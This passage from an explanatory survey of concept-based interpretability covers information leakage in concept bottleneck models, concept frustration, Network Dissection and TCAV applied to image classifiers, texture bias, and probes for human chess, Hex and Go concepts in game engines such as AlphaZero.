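CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. In the finch and sparrow example, it equals (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do. Across eight datasets, CTL correlated with the damage done by replacing the predicted concepts, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The coefficients for an older measure ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

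The scores also helped identify the causes of leakage. A small λ increases it, and so does a concept representation that can hold more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Shortening the concept list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Limiting the second part of the model to a weighted sum when the task required something more complicated increased it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a weighted sum because people can read it, but making that part easier to understand may move the complexity into the concepts, where it is harder to see.

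CTL examines concepts one at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when several predictions are combined. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure leakage across all the concepts together with I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the predicted concepts add about the answer once the true concepts are known. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare how uncertain the two are about the answer. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell as it should. But it varied with the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, though the true quantity cannot be. They tested it mainly on artificial data, so its reliability on real concepts is less clear.

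Both measures need true concept labels, which are expensive. Many recent bottleneck models get their labels from a vision-language model, a system trained on pictures with text, instead of from experts. The concepts then have human names, but another machine determines what each name applies to. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this substitution on three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They scored leakage by predicting the answer from only the least relevant concepts and checking whether the model's versions of those concepts predicted it better than the true ones. The machine-made labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with the other measures of concept quality.

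### Removing it

Rounding every concept to yes or no is the simplest remedy, but it also discards legitimate doubt. A blurred X-ray may leave it unclear whether there is a bone spur, and the second part should be able to take that into account. As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues run the first part many times with a random selection of its units switched off, round each result, and average the rounded results. On a dataset where doubt about the concept was itself a clue to the answer, this raised accuracy from 52% with plain rounding to 95%. On the dataset where only leakage could help, accuracy stayed at 50%. Averaging the scores without rounding them first let the leaked information back in.

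Almudévar and colleagues instead change the training, adding a small component that predicts each unit's value from the true concept alone and penalising the model when the prediction is poor. The penalty is low only when a unit carries no information beyond the concept it is named after. In effect, this trains the translation in both directions, from unit to word and from word to unit.

Much of a model's accuracy can come from leakage, even when it gets every listed concept right. In one test, models had to identify an object's shape, but the researchers deliberately left some relevant properties of the picture off the concept list. The ordinary bottleneck model got 100% of the concepts and 99.9% of the shapes right. With the strictest version of the new penalty, concept accuracy was still 100%, but shape accuracy fell to 24.9%, so the listed concepts supported only about a quarter of the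 correct answers. The drop was much smaller for birds, from 77.6% to 73.5%.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a fall is nothing to regret, because it means the answers depend less on unnamed information. This seems right as a claim about interpretability. But few people would choose to use the 24.9% model, and the case for leakage starts from that fact.

### A defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), observes that a model without leakage can be accurate only if its concept list is complete. Formally, I(Y; X | C) must be close to zero, which means that the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y once we know the concepts C. Real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. When the list is incomplete, a model has to get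 the missing information through leakage to be accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defines *benign leakage* by two conditions. The extra part of the representation should hold the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Each named concept should also keep its own information in an identifiable place, so that a person can change it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, training also penalizes wrong answers that the model gives after all the named concepts have been set to their true values.

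The main experiment classified birds using only 22 named concepts. The leaky model had 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones and identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with almost no leakage. The two predicted the named concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also did better when it received corrections. To see whether the two models used the concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted units for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, while the leaky model without the extra penalty shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky model.

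The paper therefore argues that the usual complaint is hard to defend. By the standard measures, the leaky model is as interpretable as the other model and far more accurate. Its explanations are partial, as are those of any model with an incomplete concept list.

Improvement after a correction may be weaker evidence than it seems, though. The 2025 leakage study by Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which store each concept as a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of the two. Training often includes such corrections, and the models can learn to put extra information about the answer into whichever vector the correct label would select. The correction then helps partly because it supplies this leaked information. The study found this effect in two of five datasets. The model with 500 unnamed units is built differently, so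 the objection doesn't apply to it directly, but improvement after a correction can't by itself show that a concept's meaning matches its name.

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is convincing for someone who needs a good prediction and the ability to correct it, but it doesn't help much with translation. In the bird experiment, the model reached 48% accuracy with 22 named concepts and 73% with an additional 500 units that nobody has named. Keeping the unnamed information in separate units is an improvement, because "red wing" can then keep its meaning and people can see which part is untranslated and start to investigate what it contains.

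### When a missing concept causes a contradiction

Leakage scores can suggest that a list is too short, but they don't show what kind of concept is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini and colleagues look for missing concepts whose relationships to the existing ones conflict with how the existing ones relate to each other. For the flatworlder, the missing concept is depth. The distances to the two poles are negatively related to each other, so they should move in opposite directions. But each is also negatively related to depth, so a change in depth moves both in the same direction.

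The general condition concerns two named concepts, r and l, and an unnamed one, j. Let Z be the similarity between the two named concepts, and let S be the similarity of each to the unnamed one. The three are *frustrated*, a term from the physics of magnets, when

sign(Z between r and l) ≠ sign(S between r and j × S between l and j).

If the similarities on the round Earth were −0.5 between the two distances and −0.4 between each distance and depth, the product on the right would be +0.16. The left side is negative and the right side positive, so the condition holds, with a strength of 0.16. The table applies the rule to the cases the researchers tested.

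| Case | Named concepts | Relation between them | Missing concept | Its relation to each | Frustrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Earth | Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | − | Depth | −, − | Yes |
| Flat Earth | The same | − | Depth | 0, 0 | No |
| Sarcastic headlines | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | − | Strength of sentiment | +, + | Yes |
| Gulls and terns | White upperparts, gull-like shape | + | Solid wing pattern | +, − | Yes |

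In practice the missing concept isn't available, so the researchers take candidates from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. For each pair of named concepts, they search the dictionary for the entry that produces the strongest contradiction. The overall score is the average strength of these contradictions across all pairs.

They also need a suitable notion of similarity. The ordinary one is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which counts every part of activation space equally, including parts that have no bearing on the task. The *task-weighted* version uses a separate classifier trained on the same task. At each activation a near the classifier's borderline between "yes" and "no", they calculate the direction g(a) in which a small change would affect the answer most. They then average these directions into a matrix,

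F = average of p(a)(1 − p(a)) g(a)g(a)ᵀ,

where p(a) is the classifier's probability of "yes". The similarity of two concept vectors q and d becomes qᵀFd divided by √(qᵀFq) × √(dᵀFd).

The vectors q = (1, 1) and d = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is zero. If F gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01, then qᵀFd = 0.99 and both square roots are √1.01. Their similarity under F is therefore 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98, which means the two directions are nearly the same for this task.

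Because of this weighting, the score could distinguish the round Earth from the flat one in the simulations, which the ordinary similarity could not do. The model's task in those simulations was to determine whether buried treasure lay within a given distance.

The weighting also prevents the method from finding contradictions when the classifier is linear, because g(a) then points the same way for every input. All the similarities are exactly +1 or −1, and their signs can never conflict. The method can find a contradiction only if different features affect the answer for different inputs.

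A frustrating concept does harm even if nobody is looking for it. The researchers generated 600 artificial datasets in which they could set how an unnamed concept related to the named ones. For this artificial world, they derived the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the named concepts alone:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)].

T₁ is the useful signal in the named concepts. T₃ is the part of the unnamed concept's signal that can be inferred from the named ones, T₄ is the part that can't, and σ² is noise. Frustration affects accuracy mainly through T₂, which is positive if the unnamed concept pushes the answer in the same direction as the named ones and negative if it pushes the opposite way. With T₁ = 1, T₃ = 0.2 and a denominator of 1, the best accuracy is 80% when T₂ = 0.3 and 71% when T₂ = −0.3.

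The trained models followed the same pattern. Bottleneck models were less accurate on frustrated datasets and worse at predicting the named concepts. An ordinary network did about equally well whether the unnamed concept opposed or reinforced the named ones (p = 0.13), so the frustrated tasks were not simply harder. Leaving a concept out of the vocabulary can therefore make a model worse at predicting the named ones.

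In tests on real data, Parisini and colleagues used 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic, and photographs of gulls and terns. For each task they trained one bottleneck model on two concepts and another on all three, then measured the contradiction between the two concepts the models shared. The contradiction was stronger when the third concept was missing (p = 0.0488 in both tasks). Again, they found no difference in the ordinary similarity.

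This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each comparison uses ten rounds of cross-validation whose training sets overlap, so the rounds are not independent and the true p-values may well be above 0.05. All the tests also compare a case known to be frustrated with one known not to be. A researcher with a single model and an unknown gap has nothing to compare it with, and the paper gives no threshold score for concluding that a concept is missing.

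The method misses concepts that agree with the existing ones, as well as unrelated ones such as depth on the flat Earth. A vocabulary could lack many concepts of both kinds without producing any contradictions.

When the method finds a contradiction, it produces only an unnamed dictionary entry. In both real tasks, the researchers chose the missing concept themselves and already had a name and training labels for it. They showed that adding the right concept reduces the contradiction, but with a real gap, someone would still have to work out what the entry stands for.

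## Labelling the units of early vision networks

Ordinary image classifiers have hundreds of units in each layer, and nobody decides in advance what they will respond to. In 2017, researchers published two methods for describing the inside of such networks in human words without retraining them. Network Dissection finds the word that best fits a given unit. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, measures whether the concept named by a given word affects the network's answer. Newer methods still build on both, so it matters what the two were checked against.

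### Matching a unit to an outline

A unit in a convolutional network produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each place in a picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with outlines that people had drawn around things in photographs. They merged several labelled collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "black", "cat" and "leg".

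For each unit k, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the photograph and marked every pixel above that level. If Mₖ(x) is the marked area in photograph x, and L꜀(x) is the area that people labelled with concept c, the score is the *intersection over union*:

IoU = Σ|Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ|Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|.

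The sums run over all photographs with labels of the relevant kind. Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels, people labelled 10,000 pixels "dog", and 2,000 pixels are in both groups. The union contains 5,000 + 10,000 − 2,000 = 13,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000/13,000, or about 0.15. The unit gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04.

This cutoff is low. If the unit and the concept each cover 5,000 pixels, they pass with an overlap of 385 pixels, less than 8% of either area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that the cutoff has no stated justification and that even the best published examples score only about 0.3.

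Scores are low partly because each unit marks only 0.5% of positions, so it can't cover much of a common concept. If sky fills 10% of the pixels, a unit that marks nothing but sky can score at most 0.005/0.10 = 0.05. A unit unrelated to a concept that covers 5% of pixels would score about 0.005 by chance. A score of 0.04 is therefore usually good evidence that the unit and the word are connected, but not that they pick out the same thing.

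In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the units in the last convolutional layer that were labelled with the name of an object. The percentages in the table are calculated from the standard sizes of these layers.

| Network | Trained to recognise | Units in layer | Units with an object label | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Objects | 256 | 49 (19%) | 21 |
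| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 (32%) | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | Objects | 2,048 | 858 (42%) | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 (38%) | 84 |

Other units received labels for textures, parts or colours, so the total share of labelled units is higher. The results for places are more impressive, because the training labels were words for scenes, such as "kitchen" and "coast", and never for the objects in them.

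*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies a later version of the method to VGG-16, another network trained on places. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The 512 units in its layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In this version, a segmentation program drew the outlines instead of people, and the program's own average IoU on objects was only 23.4%.

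### Checking the labels

The 2017 study also had people check the labels. Raters saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated a unit of AlexNet and judged whether the label described most of them. They accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted more of the descriptions written by other people, 91% and 82% respectively.

These figures cover only the units that people had already managed to describe, 194 of the 256 in the last layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. Nobody checked the labels on the remaining units, where a machine-only concept would be most likely to appear.

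A rater who looks only at the strongest activations also can't tell when a label is too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active for the first three because its concept is "pet". A rater who sees only those three has no reason to reject "animal", since they all show animals. IoU over all six pictures does distinguish the labels, giving "pet" 3/3 = 1, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 3/6.

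Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 such measures by deleting half of the correct concept labels or adding extra ones and checking whether the score fell. IoU, the score used in Network Dissection, was one of only five that passed both tests, while judging the top images, the human check meant to validate that score, failed.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues forced individual units in VGG-16 to output zero to test whether the network uses the labelled units. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. With those four set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of place barely changed.

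This is good evidence that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize ski resorts, and the labels of those units make sense. But the researchers chose the units by the damage their removal caused and only then looked at the labels, so the result doesn't show that a unit labelled "airplane" is necessary for detecting airplanes. According to the philosophical critique, it probably isn't, and removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably do little harm to the network's ability to detect airplanes.

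### Units that matched nothing

A unit was not counted if no concept scored above 0.04. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, lists several reasons a sensible unit could be left out. Its concept might be missing from Broden, perhaps because it is awkward to name, like the corner of a room. The concept might be too specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so overlap too little with "chair". Or several units might represent one concept jointly, so that none of them matches it alone.

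All of these are concepts people have. A unit that represents a machine-only concept would get the same low scores, so a low score doesn't show whether a unit represents an unfamiliar concept, a familiar one that the method missed, or nothing useful.

The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixed them without losing information. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated outputs and 51.9% with the originals, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. They took this as evidence that training tends to line concepts up with single units. The result also means that the method can find many human concepts in one network and few in another that contains the same information.

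There is some evidence that the poorly matched units are not idle. The 2020 study found that units important for many kinds of place matched human concepts best, while units important for one kind or none matched less well. A unit that helps with only one kind of place is still useful, but we don't know whether it represents a specialised human concept, a machine-only concept or a rough mixture of cues.

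The share of units that people can interpret also depends heavily on which images they are shown. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) used computer-generated images designed to activate AlexNet's units as strongly as possible. Fewer than 5% of the units in the last convolutional layer produced images that people consistently recognised as familiar objects. People had earlier been able to describe about three quarters of the units from patches of real photographs. The tests differ in several ways and the 5% counts only objects, but such a large gap suggests that neither figure is a fixed property of the network.

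Later methods have widened the vocabulary but have not really solved the problem of leftover units. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaces the human outlines with CLIP, a vision-language model, so researchers can try any list of words. The paper warns that the method may fail on specialised pictures, such as astronomical ones, and that some units are too complicated for a simple description. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies the method to vision transformers and keeps only the units with a sufficiently strong match. That is reasonable for getting trustworthy labels, but it removes the units that would matter in a search for new concepts.

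### Starting from a human concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe interpretation as a function from the machine's space of activations to a human space of concepts. In practice, their method, TCAV, starts with a human concept. In the earlier example of stripes and zebras, a linear classifier learns to separate a layer's activations for striped things from its activations for random photographs. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

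The next step is to see what happens to the zebra score when the activation moves slightly in that direction. Let f(x) be the layer's activation for photograph x, and let h be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it. The sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h lists how much the score changes as each number in the activation grows. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

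Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), so S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and a small move towards stripes raises the zebra score. The gradient for another is (−1, 0.5), so S = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, and the same move lowers the score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

The score counts only the sign of S, so a photograph with S = 0.001 contributes as much as one with S = 10. When sensitivities are close to zero, small changes in the vector can therefore flip many of their signs and shift the score considerably. *α-TCAV* (2026) analyses this mathematically and finds that the yes-or-no count can make the score highly variable, and that in some cases the variation does not disappear.

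Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs for comparison each time. They kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had appeared important for zebras, but it failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important. The test helps guard against noise, but each run used the same pictures of the concept, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different collection of striped things.

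In the strongest check, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. In one version the word always matched the picture, while in the others it was wrong at varying rates. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network depended on them. For cabs, every network had relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied with how reliable the captions were. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. By contrast, 50 people who looked at heat maps of the important pixels identified the more important concept, picture or caption, only 52% of the time.

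The captions provided a known answer, which is rare in this field. But the researchers had supplied both candidate concepts themselves, so the experiment tested whether TCAV could choose between two explanations they already had, not whether it could find one they hadn't thought of.

Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with a doctor's judgement, using a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the mildest disease, grade 1, the network gave considerable weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often graded these cases too high. The network was probably wrong here, and the doctor could say which concept it should weigh less.

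TCAV has no equivalent of an unmatched unit, because it doesn't try to label the network's units. If the zebra score also depends on something that nobody thought to photograph, the results won't show it.

### Changing the photographs changes the answer

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues applied both methods to a network trained on images of places, first with photographs from the ADE20k collection and then with photographs from the Pascal collection. The network stayed the same, so differences in the results had to come from the pictures and their labels.

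Of 123 units labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Another was labelled "tent" using one collection, with a score of 0.042, barely above the cutoff of 0.04, and "bus" using the other, with a score of 0.279. The label from one collection usually scored below the cutoff in the other, which counts against the possibility that these units respond to both things. Some of the remaining units received related labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

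The concept vectors changed even more. Across 32 concepts, the cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors averaged only about 0.08, so they were nearly at right angles, although the classifiers behind them identified their concepts reasonably well.

Two nearly unrelated directions can both identify the same concept. Suppose a layer records stripes twice, in its first number and in its second, and the rest of the network uses only the first. A classifier trained on one set of photographs might learn the direction (1, 0), and a classifier trained on another might learn (0, 1). Both recognise stripes perfectly, but only moving along the first direction changes the zebra score. The TCAV result could therefore show that stripes matter or that they don't, depending on which photographs were used to train the classifier.

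More recent work describes the same weakness. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that a vector depends on which random photographs researchers draw and on chance in training the classifier. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), small changes to the examples can shift importance scores substantially, and neighbouring layers often give inconsistent results. A concept's score also includes the effects of other concepts that tend to occur with it. If most striped things in the examples are animals, the vector for "striped" may partly represent "animal".

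Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing photographs that resemble the network's training data. This would probably help, but it can't provide a label that the dataset lacks. They also fitted a simple model that explains the network's predictions as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. With ADE20k's labels, the explanation for "hockey arena" included an ice rink, a goal and a grandstand, while with Pascal's it consisted of "plaything" and "road".

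### A cat with an elephant's skin

A label can also be the wrong translation even if it fits every ordinary photograph. An elephant's shape and skin normally appear together, so a unit that detects only the skin could match human outlines of elephants quite well.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by making pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

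| Who or what classified the picture | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training images seem to be the main cause. After being retrained on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by those of random paintings, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. On ordinary ImageNet, a network that could use only 9 × 9 pixel patches had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time, so a classifier can do well there without learning the overall shape of objects.

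Later studies have questioned how well the pictures separate shape from texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds examples where the separation is poor, and notes that all 1,280 pictures came from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further problems. The "texture" contained colours and small pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

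Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, where people kept 76%. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, or the form of small parts. With modern training, the same architecture kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid, much closer to the human result.

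The smoothing left about half of the measured texture in place, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape, so the 80% and 28% don't show which cue matters more to the network. The gap between 28% and 76% is more informative, since people and the network saw the same pictures. It supports the original finding that older classifiers recognised objects differently from people, even if "texture" was the wrong word for the difference. "Texture" and "local shape" are both human categories, and whatever the network responds to may not fit neatly into either.

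### When the right word is missing

Network Dissection and TCAV found human concepts in networks that nobody had taught those concepts. The airplane unit and the planted captions are convincing examples, and the labels for ski resorts make sense. In all these cases, researchers already had a word for what they found.

Network Dissection may return a wrong word if the right one is missing from its vocabulary. For the unit that is active for pets, deleting "pet" from the vocabulary leaves "dog" as the best word. "Dog" scores 0.67, far above the cutoff of 0.04, so the score does not indicate that a better word exists.

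Real units can have the same problem. In the 2020 study, deliberate changes to a photograph of a ski resort, too slight for people to notice, made VGG-16 classify it as a bedroom. Units labelled "bed" and "sofa" became more active in parts of the image with no bed or sofa. These units evidently also respond to patterns that people can't see, like the non-robust features in other classifiers. "Bed" correctly translates the part of the unit's behaviour that people can check with ordinary photographs, but it is misleading about the rest.

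## Human chess and Go concepts inside engines that beat humans

Early image classifiers learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled, so human concepts could easily have come from that data. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts it has developed through play.

Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result, and the search uses these outputs to explore continuations. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, although AlphaZero's superhuman results come from both.

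### Probing every layer throughout training

The network has 20 layers, each with 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 per layer. To label positions, the researchers used short programs that take a position and return a number. Some came from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose developers had written formulas for concepts like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116, including one that checks whether a player still has both bishops.

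"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games to train a separate linear probe for each concept, at each layer, at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps. Each probe was trained on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions. A penalty pushed most of its weights to zero, so it had to predict the concept from a small share of the activations.

For a concept with a numerical value, the probe's score on new positions was

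r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average to 5, so r² = 0.9. Always guessing the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score was 2 × accuracy − 1, so a probe that was right 75% of the time scored 0.5.

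The researchers also trained probes on the raw position, on the untrained network and on random labels. These comparisons matter because the placement of the pieces already contains all the information about concepts like king safety, and training can only make that information easier for a simple probe to read. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere, while probes for many concepts scored much higher on the trained network than on the untrained one or the raw position. This is good evidence that AlphaZero had learned to compute those concepts, or something closely related.

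### Material first, king safety later

Many concepts scored low until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. In the trained network, their scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after about layer 10. The most impressive result was predicting Stockfish's total score, which combines all its formulas into one judgement of who is winning. McGrath and colleagues did this with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onwards.

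The probes could also detect whether the player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or faced a threat of checkmate on the next move. Scores for the checkmate threat kept rising throughout the network. AlphaZero's network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead without the search.

To see which concepts affected AlphaZero's judgement, the researchers tried to predict its estimate of the game's result from a weighted sum of Stockfish's concepts. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space had detectable weights by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had detectable weights only after 8,000 steps, and these grew substantially from about 32,000. When the researchers used piece counts alone, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen.

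Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, looked at games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude understanding of material, while the 32,000-step version understood it well. The later versions differed mainly in how well they judged king safety and attacks. This roughly matches the order the weights suggest.

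AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. Almost all the earliest recorded human games open with the same pawn move, and players only gradually adopted others, whereas AlphaZero began by treating all 20 first moves alike and then narrowed them down. Separate training runs also settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others preferred a different one. People consider the replies about equally good, so the runs' preferences need not reflect different concepts.

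### Low scores and unnamed factors

Some concepts, most of them involving pawns, scored poorly at every layer, and a few scored close to zero. The probe may be the cause, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a probe with few nonzero weights can't use information that is spread over many squares. Stockfish's overall measure of threats also scored fairly low, while specific threats scored well. AlphaZero may detect the same threats as Stockfish but rate their seriousness differently.

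The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score suggest a similar disagreement. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search follows a series of captures to the end. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to account for them. In these positions, the probe differed from Stockfish's score in a consistent way that people can understand.

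For a few concepts, including threats and material imbalance, the score peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

They also looked for structure without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as Z ≈ ΩF. Each row of Z holds the 256 activations for one square, F contains 36 patterns, called factors, and Ω gives the non-negative strength of each factor at each square. Repeating this for 20 layers produced 720 factors.

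Some factors had a clear meaning. One in the first layer marked short diagonal moves, one in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, and one in layer 18 seemed to mark good squares to move to. But most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. The researchers may have chosen the wrong number of factors, the activations may not line up neatly with squares, or the factors may be too complex to understand without first understanding earlier ones.

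McGrath and colleagues concluded that they were probing only the earlier layers with their list of human concepts, and that the later layers either chose a move or computed something not on the list. In a later study, researchers searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked.

### Stockfish, Hex and Go

A concept that a probe can detect in an engine's network may make little difference to how well the engine plays. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested this on a recent version of Stockfish, which uses a neural network in place of its earlier formulas. They retrained the network six times, each time leaving out all positions with a particular concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against the normal one. Probes detected two of the concepts about equally well, but leaving out positions where only one player had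 a pair of bishops lowered the engine's Elo rating by 21.7 points, while doing the same for a pair of knights lowered it by only 10.0. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69.

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared Stockfish's network with the engine's old formulas. The two evaluated king safety differently, so a stronger network may use a different version of a human concept even when that concept has an exact formula.

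In Hex, players take turns filling cells and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied a Hex program built like AlphaZero. They probed it for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, where two pieces have two possible links, so the opponent can't block both. As a control, they shuffled the cells of each board in a fixed way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the shuffled boards from its accuracy on the original boards.

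The researchers then built boards where the program could win only by using a pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It did less well with "dead" cells, which can't affect the outcome. According to a summary in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), the program still played in these cells, even though probes had found that it encoded information about them.

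In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 9,500 Go games with human reviewers' comments on individual moves, and trained probes to predict which Go terms a comment would contain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for ELF OpenGo, a program that beat four professionals, scored 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone near a corner), 0.73 for "atari" (a threat to capture) and 0.58 for "up". Scores for simple board patterns averaged 0.98. The scores for terms were lower partly because reviewers often don't mention obvious things.

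### Do deep layers turn alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that strong engines move away from human concepts, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a string of text describing the position, followed by a move.

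The researchers took ordinary positions on six strategic themes from a collection that experts had sorted by theme. To test whether the concepts were general, they also had players rated above 2200 label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives results for the most accurate of their three types of probe.

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
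|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
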